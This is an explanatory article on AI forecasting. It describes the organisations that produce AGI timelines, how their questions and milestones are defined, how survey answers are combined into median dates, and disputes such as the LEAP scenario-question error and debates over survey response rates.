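# Forecasting AI progress: how research groups and forecasting platforms make, test and use AI timelines

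## Who forecasts AI, and for whom

AI forecasting means putting dates and probabilities on what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and on what will follow. Some questions can be settled within months, such as how well the best model will score on a given test by December. The best-known questions are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though forecasters define it differently. Most public forecasts come from a small set of nonprofits, forecasting websites and betting markets. People use them to plan grants, laws, investments or careers.

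### What an AI timeline is

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of capability. The forecaster divides 100 percentage points among future years, and may reserve some for the possibility that AI never reaches that level. The median is the year in which the running total reaches 50.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a real example. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026 the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel's members will agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. It then asked when this would happen, on the assumption that it does happen before 2100. The experts' median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying those chances by 0.8 gives a rough overall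 forecast:

| By | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall column is approximate, because it multiplies summaries of many people's separate answers.

The median of 2050 applies only to futures in which AGI arrives this century. Across all futures, the cumulative probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s, assuming a straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065. A headline such as "experts expect AGI in 2050" would leave out both this condition and the spread of the forecast. A hypothetical second panel could have the same median but give a 25% chance by 2047 and a 75% chance by 2053. Its chance of AGI by 2039 might be close to zero, while the real panel's is about one in five. Anyone planning for the 2030s therefore needs to know the spread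 as well as the median.

A group's median also doesn't show how much its members disagree. The same panel was asked in 2025 how likely AI is to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar reward) by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower (cited in Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*).

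### The producers

AI Impacts sends surveys to thousands of researchers who have published AI papers. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded it in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts* entry, and it has said it is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the older AI safety organisations. By July 2022 it had received over $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also funds other groups in this field, and over $180,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts* grant list includes $345,000 for the expert survey and $620,000 of general support in 2023.

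The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs panels and tournaments. Its chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose Good Judgment Project identified people with an unusually accurate record on questions about world events. These "superforecasters" are generalists whose measured skill is mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so. Open Philanthropy later gave Tetlock money to spend on forecasting research as he chose. At its launch, FRI called the early work a proof of concept and set out to make forecasts useful outside experiments. FRI's *About FRI* lists expert panels, methods for rewarding honest answers about the distant future, and conditional policy forecasts, which estimate how adopting a given policy would change an outcome. Its AI panel, the source of the 2050 figure, is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). FRI's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year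 survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. It questions the same people repeatedly, so a change in the results is more likely to mean that people changed their minds than that different people answered. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to create such a panel.

Epoch AI and METR are best known for measurements that other people use to build forecasts. Epoch AI, led by executive director Jaime Sevilla, tracks how much computation developers use to train their models, how efficient the algorithms are and how models score on tests. It has also built its own timeline models. Its unusually detailed *Funders* page lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, totalling about $47.8 million, nearly half of it from the October 2026 grant. The other donations with stated amounts total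 roughly $2.2 million. Epoch AI also does paid work for organisations whose futures it studies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and holds some semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It says it asks for full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its new model's score.

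METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little or no human help. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. On its *Why donate?* page, METR calls this research "central to forecasts of when AI will have transformative impacts". The page is meant to raise money, but the claim is fair, since LEAP, the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues and several timeline models all use the measure. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts a large amount of free model use from the companies it evaluates.

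The AI Futures Project makes models and scenarios of AI progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, runs it. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that follows one possible path from the AI of that year to systems that automate AI research. Its AI Futures Model turns assumptions about that automation into probability distributions over dates. The project says its main funders are the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor.

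RAND, the American policy research organisation, analyses forecasts for people in government and runs a forecasting programme with a public leaderboard. The review by Sarma and colleagues comes from its Center on AI, Security, and Technology, which funded it from operating income and philanthropic gifts. Language models drafted most of the text, and researchers directed, checked and revised it. That is a reason to treat the review more as a guide to other people's work than as evidence.

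Anyone can forecast on the websites Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus scores its users and publishes their combined forecast as the "community prediction", while Manifold runs markets in play money. Metaculus also holds contests, including a seasonal cup that draws hundreds of entrants for a prize pot of $5,000, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Kalshi and Polymarket are larger and use real money. Traders there buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a chance of about 30%. The Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that they have millions of users in the United States alone.

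Many of the nonprofits share funders and people. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has funded AI Impacts and an FRI panel, and has provided most of Epoch AI's funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported AI Impacts, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, and METR has received donations on its recommendation. Kokotajlo once contributed to AI Impacts. Ajeya Cotra, who built an influential timeline model for Open Philanthropy, now works at METR. Both she and Kokotajlo gave feedback on the RAND review. These ties don't show that any funder has influenced a result, but they are relevant to Sarma and colleagues' argument that the shift toward earlier dates is a stronger signal because independent methods agree on it. The methods do differ, but the people who use them often share funders, colleagues and the same few measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than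 the number of organisations would suggest.

### The users

From the start, AI Impacts wrote for researchers whose work relates to AI, philanthropists who fund such research, and policy-makers. The audience still includes all three groups and now includes others as well.

Philanthropic funders have the most direct use for a forecast date. A grant that trains researchers for a decade is worth less if the decisive years come sooner, and Open Philanthropy had a model built to address the question. AI companies use measurements more than dates. METR developed an early version of a policy under which a developer adds safeguards as its models pass measured levels of capability, and many developers have since adopted similar policies. Governments buy advice. The European AI Office has contracts or consultations with both METR and Epoch AI, and the British technology ministry has also consulted Epoch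 AI. Epoch AI's clients also include investors, among them a unit of the hedge fund Bridgewater. The founder of one forecasting start-up told the Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers. People choosing careers also use timelines, often through 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that published a review of AGI forecasts in 2025.

These users need different parts of a forecast's probability distribution. A student considering a six-year doctorate wants the probability that AI changes the field before she finishes. A ministry that takes ten years to build an institution should consider the earliest quarter of the distribution, even if it accepts the median. A fund manager may not need forecasts beyond next year.

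A probability alone may not help any of them decide. Sarma and colleagues think officials have underused forecasts partly because an official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. Conditional forecasts are meant to provide that information, but someone has to ask for them, and until recently that was expensive. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes two earlier options: hiring a team of superforecasters, which cost thousands of dollars and took several weeks, or searching markets and platforms that cover only a small sample of general-interest questions.

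### How the field grew

Since the 1950s, people have guessed when thinking machines would arrive. Around the turn of the century, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil argued that human-level AI would follow once an ordinary computer matched the brain's computing power. Organised efforts to collect forecasts came later. The forecasting platform Metaculus opened in 2015. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published a survey of expert opinion in 2016, and Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of AI researchers in 2018, in which the median forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 2061.

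In 2020 Cotra finished her model for Open Philanthropy, which estimated the computation needed for transformative AI by comparison with brains and evolution, and gave a median arrival date of about 2050. Tom Davidson extended this work in 2023, asking how fast AI would improve once it began to speed up AI research. In 2022 FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and subject experts forecast catastrophic risks and tried to change one another's minds. After months of structured argument, the two groups still disagreed substantially about the risk from AI.

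The median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task then fell from 2060 to 2047 between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, a larger change in one year than in the several years before. A survey run every year or two can't track such changes closely, and the newer projects update more often. METR published its time-horizon measure in March 2025 and has added new models since. LEAP began its first round in the summer of 2025 and now runs a new one about every month. The AI Futures Project released a new version of its model in December 2025 and moved to quarterly updates in 2026.

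In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) calls 2026 the year prediction markets went from an obscure hobby to a multi-billion-dollar industry. AI systems also became forecasters that year. In September, an AI entrant won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which a group of language models estimates the chance of disasters, including ones AI might cause.

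Forecasting follows roughly the same steps whether people or models make the forecast. First, someone writes a question that a later reader can settle. Answers then come from surveys, panels, platforms, markets, or a model that extends measured trends. As questions close, researchers can score the forecasters, compare old AI forecasts with what happened, and measure how well AI systems forecast. Users still have to interpret forecasts that disagree and decide what to do with them, and funders have to judge whether the work was worth paying for.

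## Writing a question that can be settled

Nobody can score an answer to "When will AGI arrive?", because two people could look at the same system in 2032 and disagree about whether it had arrived. The question writer therefore has to specify a milestone (what the AI must be able to do), the evidence that would show the AI has reached it, a judge for disputed cases, and a deadline after which the question closes even if nothing has happened. Forecasters call these rules the resolution criteria. Some well-known AI forecasts answer questions with all four parts, while others answer questions with little more than a milestone.

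### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus opened its first AGI question in January 2020. In its original form, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, AGI means a single software system that can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test (judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell them apart) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
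- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

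The system must also be "unified", so a developer can't qualify by combining four specialised programs. It must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. Either a public demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developer counts as evidence. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day someone first describes the system and its abilities in public, even if the verdict comes later.

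This detail makes the outcome easier to agree on, but it also moves the question away from what most people want to know. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so it might fail that clause even if it solved every problem on the paper. The question also can't resolve yes until a system passes every test, and AI companies have little commercial reason to work on an old video game. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market that borrowed the Metaculus milestone, one trader bet on "no" because of the game and the "unified" clause. That was a reasonable bet, but it is little evidence of how general AI's abilities would be.

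Metaculus now gives the question a more modest title, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), and keeps it open until 2200. An old headline about Metaculus's date for AGI may therefore refer to a milestone that the site no longer calls AGI.

In August 2020 Metaculus added a harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* is a market that copies the question's criteria and resolves by them. The Turing test in these criteria lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and has judges who try to expose the machine. The system must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware. It must average 90% on a large set of exam-style questions from many fields, with at least 75% in each field, and solve 90%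 of a set of interview-level programming problems, giving only one answer to each.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises this definition as too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. Robotics lags behind other fields, so an AI might do remote office jobs or help with research well before it could build the car. The tests also don't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Both criticisms seem right, so the date could be too late or too early for someone who cares about jobs or research. Metaculus still listed both questions as open in July 2026.

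An AI can clearly pass a test and still leave open whether it has general intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a test in which judges picked the AI as the human 73% of the time, while top models still made mistakes that few people would, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry".

### Milestones with no outside test

The AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, use very broad milestones, and nobody has the job of deciding when AI has reached them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, in which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour means that every occupation is fully automatable, so that "unaided machines can accomplish it better and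 more cheaply than human workers". For both milestones, respondents were to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

Respondents were also told to "think feasibility, not adoption". For the survey's narrower tasks, feasible meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to. AI could reach such a milestone without anyone building the system, so an observer in 2047 might find no event showing that it had been reached. The definitions work for a survey of beliefs, but they make it hard to tell afterwards who was right.

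The Forecasting Research Institute is more specific in its AGI question for LEAP, its expert panel. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The professional's performance is fixed at its 2025 level, and running the AI may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The panel itself decides by majority whether the milestone has been met. A footnote in the institute's own post describes the milestone more loosely, as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

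The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. One is the automated coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says arrives when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. For its calculations, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) expresses this as a comparison of output, in which an automated coder deployed today would be as productive on its own as human coders working without any AI.

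A reader of the AI Futures Project's update objected that no company actually has to choose between its engineers and its AI. A company that gave up either would fall behind its rivals, so nobody could settle a dispute by watching what happened. A member of the team agreed that this was a weakness but said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. Another reader suggested waiting until AI spending reaches a set fraction of a company's payroll. Accountants could check that, but falling AI prices could keep spending low even as AI took over the work.

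AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* says a company reaches the project's earlier milestone, the superhuman coder, when 5% of its computing budget could run 30 AI agents for every human research engineer, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. Someone with access to the company's records could try to measure that. The automated coder is closer to a question people care about, but it leaves much more to judgement, even within the team. To connect this milestone to data, the forecasters estimate what time horizon an automated coder would need at an 80% success rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's median is one year of skilled human work, and his colleague Eli Lifland's is 125 years. Replacing Kokotajlo's figure with Lifland's moves the model's date from October 2028 to December 2029.

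| Milestone | What AI must be able to do | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Nobody | None |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | Nobody | None |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Turing test, pronoun puzzles, SAT mathematics, one Atari game | Three-person vote if disputed | 2200 |
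| Metaculus, "first general" | Two-hour Turing test, model car, exam questions, programming problems | Public evidence, or a three-person vote | End of 2199 |
| LEAP's AGI | Beat 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost | Majority of the panel | 2100 |
| Automated coder | Be worth more to an AI company than all its human software engineers | Nobody named | None |

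Physical work is one of the largest differences between these definitions. HLMI and full automation of labour include plumbing and surgery, LEAP's AGI excludes them, and Metaculus's harder question includes a single manual task. The labels don't show these differences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses HLMI to mean "human-level machine intelligence", which machines reach when they can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is far easier than meeting the other survey's definition of HLMI, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but both surveys' results are cited as HLMI forecasts.

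### How far the wording moves the date

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116, 69 years later. Yet the two milestones look almost identical. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

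The same gap appeared in other surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years, and of HLMI within about 45 years. In the 2022 survey, the 50% dates were 2164 for full automation and 2060 for HLMI.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why respondents gave later dates for full automation than for HLMI, but they list several possible causes. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the dates for full automation might include the risk of war or some other catastrophe. The preceding questions may also have influenced the answers about full automation, because respondents had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named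 a job likely to be among the last to be automated. People may give later dates after thinking about a specific job, such as a surgeon's, than after thinking about "tasks" in general. Some may have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or answered about adoption despite the instruction not to.

The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations. But unless the respondents expected very large disruptions to science, at least one of the two dates can't reflect a settled view of when machines will outperform people. Most summaries quote only 2047, which hides this problem.

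The form of the answer also affects the forecast. The researchers asked half the respondents for the chance of a milestone by given dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and the other half for the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For HLMI, the first method put the 50% point 34 years away, in roughly 2057, and the second put it 17 years away, in roughly 2040. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so the team weighted them equally to get the 2047 figure.

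That 17-year gap is larger than the much-discussed 13-year fall in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The fall is still evidence that opinion changed, because the team used both methods in both years, and even the later of the two 2023 dates came before the combined date from 2022. A survey that keeps its wording fixed can be better evidence of a change in opinion than of the date itself.

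### Conditional and unconditional dates

Many published dates are conditional. LEAP's 2050, for example, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Suppose a single forecaster gives the panel's median answers: an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a median of 2050. Her overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Her unconditional median is the year when her overall chance reaches 50%, which requires a conditional chance of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The panel's conditional chance is 75% by 2065, so a straight line between the two dates puts her unconditional median halfway between them, in 2057 or 2058.

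The correction grows quickly as the chance of AGI this century falls. If that chance is 60%, the conditional chance would have to reach about 83%. If it is below 50%, she has no median before 2100, though she could still truthfully say "2050, if it happens this century".

Metaculus avoids this condition by letting users place probability beyond the end of the date range. In one snapshot of the "weakly general" question, the community prediction put 2.3% after 2200, and in one snapshot of the harder question it put 1.7% beyond the range. The site's medians already include this probability.

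The AI Impacts method, by contrast, gives no probability to HLMI never arriving. The researchers fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and then average the curves. A gamma distribution always reaches 100% eventually, so a respondent who thinks HLMI may never come can only be represented as someone who expects it very late. The HLMI date also assumes that science continues undisturbed. A respondent who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 on that assumption, and who sees a 10% chance of a disaster that would rule it out, has an overall probability of 45%. The survey's 2047 and LEAP's 2050 therefore apply to different milestones under different assumptions, even though the dates are close.

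### When no fact will settle the question in time

A forecaster who answers a question about 2100 will probably never learn her score. One remedy is to ask about a number that somebody will publish soon. LEAP, for instance, has asked how long a time horizon at an 80% success rate METR will have measured by the end of 2026. Anyone can check the answer, but the question covers only a small part of what people mean by AI progress.

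For broader questions, the writer can use someone's later opinion in place of a fact. Forecasters in the XPT, the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, were asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The Manifold market on "weak AGI" relied on agreement among "industry experts", and one potential bettor refused to take part because he considered them biased. LEAP's majority vote is better defined because everyone knows who is on the panel, but LEAP is a three-year survey, and someone would have to reconvene the panel to hold a vote in 2050. In all these cases, the forecaster has to predict both what AI will do and how the judge will assess it.

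That second forecast caused a problem for LEAP in November 2025. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and the institute asked them what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid". The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

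Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the EA Forum, noticed the problem, and another member, titotal, explained it in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A reader might want to know how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to pick "rapid" as its most common answer, or what share of the panel will pick it. The institute asked about the share, but a footnote described the panel's most common answer, and the main text was written as if the institute had asked how likely rapid progress is.

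These quantities differ even for someone who reasons perfectly. One panellist might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Her expected share is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10% = 25%, which is higher than her probability. A second panellist might also answer 25% even though his probability is zero, because he expects a quarter of his colleagues to read the description loosely and choose "rapid" anyway.

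Converting the published 23% into a probability of rapid progress requires the same assumptions. If every panellist would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and nobody would otherwise, an expected share of 23% means a probability of 23%. If only 70% would choose it after rapid progress, and nobody would otherwise, the probability is about 33%. Under the first panellist's assumptions, it is about 17%. The institute hadn't asked for these assumptions, so nobody could make the conversion.

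Even the best answer to the question as asked depends on the scoring rule. The first panellist thinks the share has a one-in-five chance of being 85% and a four-in-five chance of being 10%. If the institute penalises the square of her error, she should answer 25%, the average weighted by her probabilities. If it penalises the absolute error, she should answer 10%, the more likely value. The institute used squared error, according to titotal, who doubted that many people would work out the best answer in the middle of a long survey. The scenarios alone ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had misread the question.

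The institute revised its text to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The revision corrects the description, but it can't show how respondents understood the question. Bouchard also argued that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected less progress could only choose "slow" as the nearest match. The institute agreed to make clear that the figures were about which of three descriptions was the best match.

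The institute's researchers chose this design because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, which would leave a direct question about rapid progress with no agreed answer to score. One of them, Ezra Karger, also argued that a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of how everyone else will vote. He added that this was one question in a long report whose five main findings each had other support. titotal accepted that the rest of the report was still valid, but pointed out that only a few of its 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general, and that readers were most likely to quote this one.

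The need for scoring justifies asking about the panel's vote, but not leaving out the direct question. titotal proposed asking both. Panellists would first give their own probability for each scenario, which would not be scored. They would then estimate the chance that each scenario becomes the panel's most common choice, and how many colleagues would recognise rapid progress if it came. The institute could score these later answers in 2030 and would still know what its experts believed, although an already long question would become longer.

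## Surveys and panels of experts

AI Impacts gets answers from thousands of researchers, who spend about 15 minutes on its questionnaire and never see one another's reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute works with a few hundred experts and has asked them to debate people who disagree with them, or to answer questions every month. Neither group can check forecasts about 2050 for a long time, so readers deciding how much to trust the results have to look at who answered, how each group asked its questions, and how it combined the answers into one number.

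### Whom AI Impacts asks

AI Impacts ran its third survey in October 2023 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The team looked for researchers who had published at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, at the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. It wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered, a response rate of 15%.

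Katja Grace's October 2025 *FAQ* for AI Impacts explains how the team tried to get a typical group of respondents. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team announced the survey in advance, offered respondents about $50 each and sent many reminders. It had also watched test respondents take the survey and say aloud what they thought each question meant.

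No respondent sees every question. Software assigns most questions to a random 5% to 50% of the sample, so the team can ask more questions without making the survey longer. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered even the most-skipped question. Some critics saw the small number of answers to a particular question and wrongly concluded that most people had skipped it.

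Choosing experts by their publications is better than letting the organisers pick them, because anyone can check who qualifies. But a publication record is a poor test of forecasting skill. A researcher with a paper at NeurIPS can do machine learning research but may know little about the work of surgeons or lawyers. The rule also misses some of the people closest to the newest systems, because the leading AI companies now publish less at conferences such as NeurIPS.

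### From three answers to one date

The team fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, its shape and scale, so it usually passes near the answers instead of through them.

Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 100. She thinks it will probably come soon but could take a very long time if current methods fail. A gamma curve that matches her first two answers reaches 90% after about 35 years. No gamma curve matches all three, so any fitted gamma curve will differ from at least one of her answers.

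The headline date is the year in which the average of everyone's curves reaches 50%. Here is how that works with three invented researchers:

| By | Ann | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 70% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| 2045 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 2065 | 100% | 85% | 25% | 70% |

The group's median is 2045, which matches only Ben's view. Ann is nearly sure that HLMI will exist by then, and Carla is nearly sure that it won't. The averaged curve combines each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between them, and a reader can't separate the two from the curve alone. In the 2023 survey, the average forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. That average could result from every respondent saying 10%, or from one in ten being certain and the rest ruling it out.

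The method can also give a different date from the typical answer. In 2016 the researchers asked some respondents how many years it would take for full automation of labour to have a 50% chance of happening. The median answer was 100 years, according to an appendix to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The paper's combined figure, 122 years, came from averaging curves and included respondents who had given probabilities for fixed dates. AI Impacts links to a reanalysis of the 2023 survey with open-source code, which readers can use to try other methods.

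### Four surveys, four dates

The team collected answers for the fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the organisation's own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies and then removed people it had invited by mistake.

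| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed in six years, then moved 18 years closer over the next two surveys. The final five years of that shift took 14 months. The gap between the HLMI and full automation dates has narrowed from 104 years to 56 since 2022, but the two answers are still very hard to reconcile. Zvi discussed the 2023 results in *AI Impacts Survey* under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

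Some of the change in the forecasts could come from a change in who answered. The team kept the questions almost identical, but in 2023, the year of the largest fall, it surveyed researchers from six publication venues instead of two. Grace reports that the wider group gave similar answers about existential risk, which is reassuring, but their answers about dates could still have differed.

A better test is to ask the same people twice. *Forecasting AI Progress* did this in 2019 with some respondents from 2016, and the group's forecast for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The sample was small and the change wasn't statistically significant, so this doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic. The result is consistent with the field's expectations staying fairly steady until the early 2020s.

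The newest date also comes from answers given about 21 months before the results were published, and before METR published its time-horizon measure. The survey therefore doesn't show what AI researchers think in late 2026.

### The people who don't answer

The surveys' most quoted numbers concern risk. One question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio reports that the median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, when the mean was 18.3%. When the team pooled the answers to this question and two close variants, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

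These figures are open to a lot of doubt because the response rate was only 10%. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly objected that many AI researchers aren't worried about the risks and may never have opened the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the 2023 results.

Grace can almost rule out one version of this worry, in which unconcerned people start the survey and leave when they reach the questions about extinction. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page. Even if those who left were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the question, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile. That answer is 5%, the same as the reported median.

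The same arithmetic doesn't help with the 85% who never took part, because the true median could be almost anything if their views were different enough. Grace therefore relies on indirect evidence. The 2022 team varied the names and logos on the invitations and saw no consistent effect on the response rate. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.

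Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, and only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. Committed safety advocates are therefore very unlikely to have produced the result. The evidence is less convincing about researchers who find the survey silly, because someone who agrees to spend fifteen minutes answering questions about the future of AI may differ from a colleague who deletes the invitation, even if neither has thought much about risk.

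Grace also defends the response rate. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, with about 10% expected for invitation lists as long as hers. A similar recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. Her rate is therefore normal, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have an unrepresentative sample.

The known gaps in who responded suggest that the published dates may be slightly too late. In 2023, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to take part, and those who did expected HLMI earlier than other respondents. Employees of the leading companies are probably underrepresented too. Interviews can't easily fill that gap, as a recent project by Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, shows. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes Palisade's videos with twelve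 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One put the chance of human extinction at about half, and another at 10% or more. But Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that safety teams are overrepresented and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

Estimates of small probabilities can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, researchers gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". This group's answers were almost a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. The same reduction would turn a 5% answer into roughly 1 in 20 million.

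AI Impacts replies that, as far as Grace knows, this result has appeared only once. She argues that someone who means a tiny number but feels obliged to enter a whole percentage would choose 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see why they would choose 5. Respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. These are good reasons not to read 5% as one in 20 million, but they don't show that 5% is right, and Grace doesn't claim that they do. She thinks the forecasts are rough estimates, and that most of the forecasts must be fairly inaccurate because researchers disagree so widely. She thinks the risk figures are useful mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

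### What happened when forecasters argued

AI Impacts' respondents answer alone, so its surveys can't show whether they would still disagree after discussing their views. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 tournament, the XPT, to find out. From June to October, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the chance of disasters from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. The experts worked on these risks or on existential risk in general.

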